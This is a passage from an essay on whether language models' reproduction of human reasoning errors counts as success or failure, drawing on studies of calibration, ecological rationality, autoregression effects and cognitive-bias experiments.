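Imitation is a meaningful and demanding standard because a base model can fail to meet it, for instance by getting the proportions wrong. In the example above, a model that gives the wrong answer 99% of the time exaggerates a real human tendency. It is miscalibrated, which means that its probabilities don't match the frequencies they are supposed to predict. A single reply wouldn't be enough to distinguish it from the model that matches people.

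A model can also misjudge who is writing. Suppose 70% of students get a question wrong in a set of exam scripts, but only 2% of published answer keys do. If the opening of a document is equally likely to have come from either source, the best prediction is the average, a 36% chance of the wrong answer. Each further clue, such as a publisher's name or a crossed-out word, should move the prediction towards 2% or 70%. If the document is plainly an answer key, a model that still predicts 70% has an expected loss of about 1.19 nats, compared with 0.10 for a model that predicts 2%. Copying the students' error there is a failure even by the standard of imitation, although it would count as success in an exam script.

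Predicting that people will be more sensible than they are is equally a failure. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles, using a dataset of almost 10,000 such problems. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. For GPT-4-Turbo, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with the rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and came closer to what humans had done.

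Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, found a similar problem when they used models to simulate participants in a psychology experiment. They gave 473 adults short problems with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. The researchers then had models play people with various personalities and levels of reflectiveness. On a new set of four problems, 8% of the human participants got perfect scores. Every character played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, including the ones the prompt described as unreflective. The other three models made some of the tempting errors, but between 49% and 82% of their characters still got perfect scores. Weatherhead and colleagues call the removal of human-like error a possible "fidelity failure",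 since psychologists can't use such a simulation to learn about careless reasoning.

Both experiments used post-trained assistants, so they don't show that base models portray people as too rational. Liu and colleagues suggest one reason why even a base model might. Editors and authors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, so the written record makes people look more logical than they are. A model that imitated this text perfectly would therefore still misrepresent how people behave. "Matching people" can mean matching their behaviour or their writing, and the training loss measures only the match with their writing.

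### Predicting an error and making one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a system can copy human errors without sharing the weaknesses that cause them, because predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to work out the factors. With large enough primes, no known method of factoring is practical, though making the list is still easy. Scientific papers pose a similar problem. The scientists only had to report their results, while a model predicting the results section has to anticipate the outcome of the experiment. Yudkowsky adds that a person may spend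 an hour writing a rap battle that a model has to predict as it reads.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to mistakes. Suppose an actress knows you well enough to predict your errors and plays you on stage. If she predicts correctly, she makes your errors, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as you are. Or suppose someone asks you to invent some random words, and you say a string of nonsense ending in "mongo". Saying it takes no skill, but a mind that could read the earlier words and your social media history and give "mongo" a 20% chance would need to understand you extraordinarily well. He concludes that since the task of GPTs is different from and harder than being a human, it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

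In the forum discussion of the essay, most of the critics accepted that prediction training can reward more ability than the people who wrote the training text had. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* has since restated that argument. But one reviewer accused the essay of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then proceeding as if one had established a bolder one. The modest claim is that GPTs have a prediction task. The bolder one, in the title and the last line, is that training produces GPTs that *are* predictors and not imitators. Yudkowsky's examples support only the modest claim.

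Other critics argued that the difficulty of performing a task perfectly is poor evidence about a system that performs it far from perfectly. One of them imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the code, yet a player who wins a third of the time may be choosing at random. Similarly, a model with limited capacity will probably treat random words like "mongo" as random, and predict them poorly, rather than use capacity on guessing them. Where an error is systematic, the way to predict it with the least computation may be to run the same flawed procedure that produces it in people, in which case the model has the weakness itself as well as reproducing the output.

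There is also reason to doubt that a different task leads to a different way of thinking. Astral Codex Ten describes predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people and language models learn in similar ways from different data. Similar training doesn't guarantee similar thinking, but it would make the resemblance less surprising than Yudkowsky suggests.

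An experiment supports his claim that predicting text and writing it are different skills. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. They were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Seven people who continued for about five hours did no better than the rest. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's, beat every participant. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may be due to the unfamiliar way the software splits text.

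The result supports Yudkowsky's distinction but weakens the impression his examples give. The small model was better than people at prediction but far worse at reasoning. A model can evidently predict human text well, on average, without understanding the writers better than they understand themselves. Much of its advantage could come from having learned how often thousands of ordinary phrases occur.

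A model's human-like error has at least two possible explanations. The model may work out the right answer and predict that the writer will miss it, or it may go wrong in the same way as the writer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) favours the second explanation, a shared mechanism. It reports that changing a single word in a problem about cause and effect, so that the correct answer changes, can lead people and models into similar mistakes. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, the answers of the model gemma-4-12b correlated with individual participants' answers as well as those participants' first and second attempts correlated with each other. This similarity is striking, but a model that knew the right answers would also produce it if it predicted people's mistakes well enough. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the model can give the right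 answer when the context calls for it.

TruthfulQA offers a rough check of whether GPT-3 could have given correct answers but was imitating human error instead. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's truthfulness score from 20% to 58%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Most of the improvement came from noncommittal answers, so the test gives little sign that imitation was masking correct answers.

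It would be a mistake to call a model irrational for errors it only plays, as the actress does. A model that shares the writer's weakness is a poor reasoner as well as a good imitator, though its loss can be the same as the first model's.

### What success at the training task is worth

The main objection to this view is that a model can succeed at its training task without doing anything a user wants. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign by mistake, so that training maximizes the loss. The resulting network would give tiny probabilities to whatever people write, and its output would be gibberish. It would have succeeded completely at the task it was trained on, but nobody would see that as a reason to accept the gibberish. If low loss is worth having, the reason has to come from outside the training process. For most developers, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, the reason is that a network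 learns other useful things by learning to predict text.

A defender can reply that the example supports the view, because the fault lies with the programmer and not with the network, which did what the training procedure rewarded. Likewise, when a base model repeats a myth about heart attacks, the fault lies with whoever offered an imitator of the web as a source of medical advice. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, and it correctly implies that more imitation of the same text won't remove the myth. But a defender who gives this reply can no longer claim that the answer has no defect. The patient still has false information, and "success" now means only that the training procedure worked.

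The view that copying human error is success is most convincing for users who want imitation for its own sake, such as a psychologist who hopes to simulate how undergraduates answered the Linda problem in 1983. But even for them, a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a closer match to human reasoning. The loss is an average over trillions of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with reasoning, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting punctuation or place names while its error rate on the Linda problem moves further from the human rate. The psychologist would still have to compare the model's answers with those of real students.

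## The view that behaviour should be judged by its fit to an environment

Psychologists who study ecological rationality judge a habit by how well it fits the environment where it is used, so the same habit can be sensible in one place and foolish in another. The conjunction rule and comparisons with what people write both ignore where somebody will use an answer. If the ecological view is right, some of a language model's errors may come from habits that work well in most of the situations its training prepared it for.

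### Simon's foraging animal

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who thought the standard of rationality in economic theory was too high for people to meet. To find the best option, a person would have to know every option and its consequences, and usually do more computation than anyone can manage. Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He called the wider theory bounded rationality. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in bounded rationality.

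Simon's 1956 article describes an imaginary animal that needs only food. Food lies at scattered points, and several paths lead away from every point. The animal can see a few moves ahead. It goes to any food it sees and otherwise wanders at random. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths leave each point, and the animal can see three moves ahead and survive 100 moves between meals. Each move then brings about 1,000 new points into view (10 × 10 × 10), and the animal has 97 moves in which to spot food and still reach it. The chance that none of those 97,000 points has food is 0.9999 to the power 97,000, or about 6 in 100,000.

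The animal almost never starves, although it compares no options and calculates no probabilities. But whether its rule is a good one depends on the environment. If food were ten times scarcer, the same animal following the same rule would starve before its next meal about 38% of the time.

Simon counted some of an animal's own limits as part of its environment. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he noted that an animal's top speed and limited capacity to compute restrict what it can choose, much as external obstacles do.

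### A rule that works better with less knowledge

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd built on Simon's idea by looking for simple rules, or heuristics, and for the environments in which each one works. One of the simplest applies to questions such as which of two cities is larger. A person who recognises only one of the names chooses that one. The rule works because people write and talk more about large cities than small ones.

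The recognition rule, which is to pick the city you recognise when you recognise only one, can even give an advantage to people who know less. Suppose a quiz draws random pairs from 100 cities and asks which city in each pair is larger. Suppose also that when a player recognises just one of the two, it is the larger one 80% of the time. When the player recognises both, other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time, and when the player recognises neither, a guess is right half the time. A player who has heard of all 100 cities scores 60%, while a player who has heard of 50 can use the recognition rule on about half the pairs and scores about 68%.

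The result depends on how often recognition is right. If it were right only 55% of the time, the better-informed player would win. The rule would also do badly on a list of small towns made famous by disasters, because it relies on better-known towns usually being larger.

### Why a biased rule can predict better than a flexible one

Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain the success of simple rules partly by a result from statistics. When a rule learns from a sample and then predicts a new case, its average squared error has three parts:

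expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the new case that no rule can predict. "Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "cognitive bias", and some bias in this sense may be worth accepting.

A chain of cafés, for example, might open a new branch and need to forecast its daily number of customers. The older branches average 100 a day. The new one will average 104, though nobody knows that yet, and its daily numbers have a standard deviation of 10, so the noise, measured as variance, is 100. A flexible rule forecasts the new branch's average so far, while a rigid rule always forecasts 100.

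| Days of data | Error of the flexible rule | Error of the rigid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 50 + 100 = 150 | 16 + 0 + 100 = 116 |
| 5 | 0 + 20 + 100 = 120 | 16 + 0 + 100 = 116 |
| 25 | 0 + 4 + 100 = 104 | 16 + 0 + 100 = 116 |

The flexible rule has no bias, but with only two days of data, a good weekend makes its prediction too high. The rigid rule is off by 4 on average however much data there is, yet it predicts better until the seventh day. If the new branch had been on a busy station concourse with an average of 130, the rigid rule's squared bias would have been 900, and it would have predicted worse than the flexible rule from the first day.

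The argument supports Gigerenzer's (2018) complaint that behavioural economists interpreted departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the human mind when the flaw might be in the theory. It doesn't refute the standard picture of rationality, though, because a believer in probability theory can say that the rigid forecast follows from a strong prior belief, and that a sensible person would relax it as data came in. The result does show that when a rule is systematically off, a less biased rule won't necessarily do better.

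### The 1996 exchange

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) accused his best-known opponents, Kahneman and Tversky, who devised the Linda problem, of working backwards. He argued that they picked a convenient rule, filled in a story around it and counted every departure from the rule as an error, whereas a practising statistician studies the content of a problem and decides which assumptions suit it before building a model. He also objected to applying probability theory to a single case such as Linda, because some statisticians hold that probabilities describe only repeated events.

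Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that this objection did not apply to most of their work. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved probabilities for single events. Others concerned quantities that anyone can look up, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. (Gigerenzer counted thirteen, five of them with single-event examples.) The objection is also a weaker defence of a language model than of a student in an experiment, because people ask models about single events, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, and act on the answers.

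The part of the dispute most relevant to environments was whether people reason better with counts than with percentages. Gigerenzer argued that they should, because people learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time. The Harvard question about a positive medical test shows why counts might help. Counting people gives the answer almost at once, whereas using percentages means calculating (0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05). Gigerenzer reported that presenting such problems in counts roughly tripled the share of correct answers, and that asking about frequencies cut the error rate on the Linda problem to 20% or less.

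Kahneman and Tversky had themselves reported in 1983 that people make fewer conjunction errors when problems use counts, as Gigerenzer acknowledged. But they denied that experience with frequencies makes people good at judging them. They cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 patients from their symptoms and learned after each guess whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants were asked afterwards how often each symptom went with the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

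This evidence counts against the view that people judge well wherever they learn from natural experience, because the participants had that kind of experience. Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed all frequency judgements were accurate, and that he had proposed models to predict when they fail. That theory is better than the one his opponents attacked, but it also implies that a natural format does not guarantee sound reasoning.

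Both sides agreed that heuristics are often useful, but they disagreed about whether a useful heuristic has gone wrong when it breaks a norm. An appeal to the environment does not seem to justify breaking the conjunction rule, because no environment contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Judging people by their resemblance to a type may still work well for many of the questions people ask about one another. An ecological defence can therefore justify the habit but not the answer that breaks the rule. A separate defence of that answer is that people understood the question differently from the experimenters.

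### Rational analysis and resource rationality

Two related approaches also explain behaviour by its fit to an environment, but they keep the idea of a best solution. In rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, a researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and computational limits, derives the best behaviour under those conditions and compares it with what the system does. In resource rationality, as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths formulated it in 2020, a good strategy maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for the computation it uses. Ecological rationality requires only a heuristic that works well. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) note that, in practice, rational analysis needs a formal model of the environment, which researchers can build only for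 fairly simple environments, and that researchers who study ecological rationality have to devise each heuristic by hand.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for resource rationality in language models that write out their reasoning. They gave models the results of several trials and asked which two of a set of variables determined the outcome. With few candidates, the models mostly tested one pair after another. With more candidates, they shifted towards using each trial to rule out many pairs at once. The shift was weaker or absent for logical rules that let a single trial eliminate only a few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models weigh a strategy's benefit against the computation it requires, even though they were not explicitly rewarded for saving computation. The pattern fits that description, but the researchers infer from the structure of the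 task how much computation each strategy requires, and a model might also have learned the shift from worked solutions in which people make it.

### What next-word prediction prepares a model for

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this way of thinking to language models. It starts with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. The difference is unsurprising given the problem each bird has to solve. The paper then describes a language model's problem in Anderson's terms. The model's goal is to predict the next word (a task also called autoregression), its environment is a vast amount of internet text, and its architecture, the design of the network, determines what it can compute.

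From this they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output)

In a task with exactly one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) shouldn't matter. But a network estimates the fit imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and it tends to produce the more common text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave roughly as if it performed this calculation, not that it literally does.

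The pull towards common text, like the rigid café forecast, reduces error where the new case resembles the old ones and adds to it elsewhere. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence fits "emit" four times as well as "time", but "time" is twenty times as common. Combining the two ratios gives odds of 5 to 1 for "time". In ordinary messages, choosing "time" is right in five such cases out of six. In messages made of random words, where both words are equally common, it is wrong in four cases out of five.

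The main test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that these ciphers are useful because they separate how hard a task is from how often it appears in text. A shift of 13 takes more steps to undo than a shift of 2 when moving through the alphabet one letter at a time, but it is far more common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. The hidden message can also be any string, however unlikely.

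McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made a less likely version of each by substituting odd but grammatical words. They then shuffled that version to make a very unlikely one. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report another result from the same line of work, on counting the letters in a list. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

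| Task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters (30 compared with 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common and rare rules) | 42% | 23% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, written in a cipher with the rare shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is a poor decoding but a likely sentence for someone to write. A model that was merely bad at shifting letters would more likely have produced misspelled words.

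McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them, and they used plain prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step work. They also left post-training out of their analysis, although GPT-4 had undergone it, arguing that prediction takes up most of training. The experiments therefore show that the effects of prediction were still visible in an assistant, but not how strong they had been in the base model.

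### What has changed in later models

The figures for GPT-4 are now out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with rewards to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, o1 was still more accurate when the message was more likely, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But it did almost as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had on the most likely.

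The disadvantage on rare tasks shrank much more. Earlier models were far better at forming an acronym from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Some of the gap returned when the researchers made tasks harder. Once every word in the list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used many more tokens on the rare acronym task than on the common one, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show because it got nearly all of both right.

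One would expect these results if rewards for correct answers had added a new pressure without removing the old one. The researchers mention a simple remedy, letting a model run code. A few lines of Python decode a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, whether or not the message makes sense.

No later study repeats the whole set of tests, but several examine similar habits in newer models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on shift ciphers fell from the first letter of an answer to the second and third, except when the message consisted of English words and the shift was 3, the one attributed to Julius Caesar. In that case it was equally accurate on all three letters. This suggests that the model had memorised how common words look in the best-known cipher.

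In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings gave no evidence for one shift over another, yet each model consistently favoured some. If these preferences came only from how often each cipher appears on the internet, models trained on broadly similar text should share them. The preferences differed between models, so training details or architecture probably matter as well.

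Language models still have trouble counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. Each model whose limit they could determine counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Letting models reason first didn't change the median, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Beyond their limits, many models gave round numbers whatever the true count, similar to GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29.

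But frequency in text doesn't explain all the errors. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was short by exactly 100 in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit, and nothing suggests that these wrong numbers are more common in text than the right ones. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words. This looks more like an error in keeping a running total than a preference for familiar text.

Familiar wording still helps models with probability problems too. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, whose accuracy averaged 0.96 on standard exercises but 0.59 on ones with counterintuitive answers. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when they disguised well-known problems. They conclude that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. That seems too strong, given the difficult mathematics such models can now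 do. A model that becomes less accurate when the wording changes was relying on the wording, but it may also be able to reason.

### Which environment counts

Judging behaviour by its fit to an environment requires saying which environment is meant. *Embers of Autoregression* compares a model's habits to the human taste for fat, which evolved when fatty food was scarce and its calories were valuable, but can do harm now that doughnuts and ice cream are plentiful. Craving a doughnut may be rational relative to the environment in which the taste evolved, but probably isn't relative to the present one.

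Gigerenzer (2001) points out that the probability of a single event depends on the class of events one compares it with, and that the psychologists he opposes often assume a correct answer without specifying a class. His own standard raises a similar problem, because to say how often a habit succeeds, one has to choose a set of situations in which to count its successes. A language model has at least three plausible sets: the text it learned from, the world that text describes, and the place where someone uses it.

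If the model's environment is the text it was trained on, success means predicting what people write. The training loss already measures this, so the ecological standard becomes the same as the standard of imitation. The comparison with evolution is also weak here. Simon's animal must find food to survive, and a taste for fat once helped people survive, but a low loss does the model no comparable good.

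In the counting example, how often a number appears in text doesn't match how often collections of that size occur in the world. People write "30" more often than "29" partly because they round, so collections of 30 things aren't necessarily much more common than collections of 29. A model that leans towards 30 when in doubt has adapted to how people write about quantities rather than to the quantities themselves. In other cases, frequency in text does reflect the world. GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it is common in text because people need it.

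The setting where a model is used can differ from both. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". In a forum message this might be a helpful correction, since a strange name is often a typing error. The same habit, learned from the same text, would direct someone to the wrong account if the name came from a list of account names.

Ecological rationality usually means that a rule succeeds where someone actually uses it, which favours judging a model by its place of use rather than by its training text. On that reading, the training text can explain a model's habit but doesn't justify it, so the comparison with human heuristics is a weaker defence of language models than it may first seem. Judging by place of use is also harder for a model than for Simon's animal, which lives in one place, because the same model may serve forum readers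 and system administrators on the same afternoon. A habit that lowers its average error across all its users can still fail nearly everyone with an unusual request. How to weigh these users against each other depends on what the model is for, which studying the environment can't settle.

The view may also permit too much, since almost any habit suits some imaginable environment. A researcher who looks for a suitable environment only after seeing the behaviour can excuse almost any behaviour. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by first describing the training environment and then predicting which tasks models would do badly on. The success of their predictions is good evidence that the training environment explains many errors, but it is no reason to call those errors rational when the model makes them in a different environment.

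### Using a language model to write realistic tasks

How far text agrees with the world is partly an empirical question, and an experiment on human learning offers some indirect evidence. Jagadish and colleagues tested whether people's habits of learning are adapted to the problems of everyday life. They needed many realistic problems, so they had a language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, write them. The model first proposed quantities that might be related, such as calories eaten and body weight, and then supplied pairs of values. These were meant to be true values rather than guesses at what people would say.

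For one type of problem, predicting one quantity from another, Jagadish and colleagues collected about 10,000 generated tasks. Around 75% of the relationships were straight lines, mostly rising and passing close to zero. They then trained a separate neural network on the tasks until it could learn a new relationship from a few examples. What it learned about the usual form of relationships, which they call ecological priors, came only from these tasks.

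Like people, the network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and straight lines more easily than curves that go up and down. When it had to extend a line beyond the examples, its guesses leaned towards a line through zero, a known human bias. In another test, the network predicted the curves people had drawn to show what they thought lay behind a scatter of points. Its average squared error was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for a similar network trained on relationships that researchers had specified by hand. Across 15 experiments, which also covered sorting things into categories and making decisions, the network generally predicted people's choices better than established psychological models.

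For people, this supports the ecological view. A preference for rising lines looks like a bias in a laboratory where rising and falling lines are equally common, but it would be useful in an environment where most relationships are positive. However, Claude 2 may have written tasks that reflect what people believe about the world instead of how the world is. A network trained on them would then resemble people because the tasks already contained people's beliefs. Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated tasks with real datasets and found similar statistical patterns, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

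The experiment provides much less evidence about language models, because the network that behaved like people was not one, and Claude 2 only supplied the problems. Those problems suggest that a language model can learn a good deal about the world's structure from text, enough to produce believable relationships between calories and weight. It would take a different experiment to find out whether the model uses that structure when someone asks it to predict a weight, or gives the number people most often write.

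## The view that many alleged biases are reasonable inferences

An answer that looks biased may be a sensible inference from what the answerer knew. Philosophers and psychologists have defended many human judgements in this way. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the same defences work at least as well for language models. He uses his surrogate account, judging a model's answer as if a person had given it. He discusses three experiments in which researchers reported a bias, and argues that each time they used the wrong norm or overlooked information that made the answer sensible.

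### The card selection task

Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and each has another value on its hidden side. Which cards should you turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other"? The logical answer is the ace and the seven, because only a card that pairs an ace with something other than a two can break the rule. Turning over the two is pointless because the rule allows any value behind it. Most people, like Wason and Johnson-Laird's students, get such puzzles wrong, typically by turning over the ace and the two.

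Thorstad adopts an explanation that the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994. On their account, people treat the puzzle as an experiment. They want to know whether aces and twos go together or have nothing to do with each other, and they turn the cards that should tell them most. With p for "ace" and q for "two", the two hypotheses are:

- dependence: P(q given p) = 1
- independence: P(q given p) = P(q)

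Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty about the hypotheses by their entropy in bits, which is 1 when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The value of a card is the amount by which turning it would reduce the entropy, averaged over what might be on the back.

Suppose that p is true of 10% of cards and q of 20%, and that dependence and independence start at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If you turn the ace, you will certainly find a two under dependence and will find one 20% of the time under independence, so the overall chance of a two is 0.6. A two makes dependence five times as likely as independence, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Any other number rules out dependence and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, so turning the ace removes 0.61 bits on average. The same calculation for the other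 cards gives this table.

| Card | Possible find | Chance under dependence | Chance under independence | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace (p) | a two | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Two (q) | an ace | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Seven (not-q) | an ace | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| King (not-p) | a two | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

The two most informative cards are the ace and the two, which are the ones people usually turn. This depends on p and q both being uncommon. If p were true of half the cards and q of 80%, the seven would provide 0.31 bits, the ace 0.11 and the two 0.01, so the best pair would be the logically correct one. Oaksford and Chater assume rarity because most of the things people make rules about are rare. To find out whether a certain mushroom causes a rash, it makes sense to ask people with a rash what they ate. Questioning everyone without a rash would waste time, since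 hardly any of them will have eaten the mushroom. The model also explains why people's choices change when experimenters alter the probabilities.

Even for people, the defence relies on a generous reading of the puzzle. Someone who takes the rule to be about these four cards can fully test it by turning the ace and the seven. Turning the two makes sense only if the cards are a sample and the rule is a claim about aces and twos in general.

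Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave puzzles of this kind to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter base model. They wrote new puzzles because the training text might have contained the old ones. Some had realistic rules, such as that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport. Others had arbitrary rules, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Chinchilla had to pick two cards out of four, so a random guess would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance on realistic rules but no better than chance on arbitrary ones. People also find realistic rules much easier.

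Thorstad thinks these results roughly fit Oaksford and Chater's model, but the details fit badly. People who err mostly turn q where they should turn not-q, as the model predicts. Chinchilla made this mistake too, but in most conditions it was about as likely to turn not-p where it should have turned p. According to the table above, that second mistake replaces the most informative card with the least informative one, which makes no sense under the rarity assumption on which the defence depends. Together with the chance-level scores on arbitrary rules, this pattern looks more like guessing than an efficient search for information.

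Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla can interpret the puzzle logically when it has reason to, because its answers became more logical after "five rounds of pretraining". Dasgupta and colleagues actually put five solved examples in the prompt and did no further training. The examples reduced errors, especially on realistic rules, but accuracy on arbitrary rules stayed low whichever examples they used. Thorstad's point holds better for a simpler task, which required inferring, for instance, that puddles are smaller than seas if seas are bigger than puddles. Five examples with made-up words brought Chinchilla close to a perfect score on that task.

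He also argues that models are better candidates for this defence than people. Critics of Oaksford and Chater doubt that people can do such calculations in their heads, whereas a large network has plenty of computing power. But a network that could do a calculation hasn't necessarily done it, and Chinchilla's errors suggest that it didn't.

### Drug interactions

Thorstad's defence is more convincing in his second case. Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, reported that a model leaned towards the answers it had met most often, which they compared to availability bias in people. The model had to read a sentence about two drugs and put it in one of five classes. Four of these were for different kinds of statement about an interaction, such as its effect or advice about it, and the fifth, "negative", was for sentences that reported none. In the dataset, 85.2% of cases were negative. (Thorstad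 writes that the model was GPT-3, but Lin and Ng used versions of BERT, an earlier model from Google. The slip doesn't affect his argument.)

Lin and Ng then replaced every medical term in the sentences with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model with no information about the drugs would guess evenly, putting 20% of these sentences in each class, so they scored bias as the distance from 20%. After training on all 25,296 examples, the model classified 72% of the blanked sentences as negative, a bias score of 52 points for that class.

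A Bayesian would reject the 20% figure. If blanked sentences are equally common in all five classes, the blanking is not evidence for any class, so by Bayes' rule the probability of each class is its share of the dataset. For "negative" that is 85.2%. The best guess for a blanked sentence is therefore always "negative", which is right about 85% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing evenly among the classes. Thorstad concludes that the model, if anything, relied too little on what it had learned.

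He adds that the 20% depends on how many labels the dataset has. If its makers had used a single label for all interactions, an even guess would have put 50% of the same sentences in the negative class. A norm for reasoning about drugs shouldn't change because someone merges labels in a dataset.

This reply seems right, but it shows only that the experiment didn't detect a bias, not that the model had none. A blanked sentence contains no evidence about the drugs, so it can't show whether a model ignores such evidence. A better test would use sentences with clues of known strength. Suppose some wording is ten times as common in reports of interactions as in negative sentences. Without that clue, the odds are about 5.8 to 1 against an interaction. With it, they are about 1.7 to 1 in favour. A model that still answered "negative" would be giving too much weight to how common negative sentences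 are.

The 85.2% figure also describes only one dataset. A pharmacist may ask about two drugs because a patient has fallen ill after taking both, and interactions will be more common among such questions than in the dataset. The model's habit would then be a poor inference about the patient, though it would be a reasonable one about the next sentence in the dataset.

### Wrong code in the prompt

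Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had first considered whether the share was above or below 10%, and 45% among those who had considered 65%.

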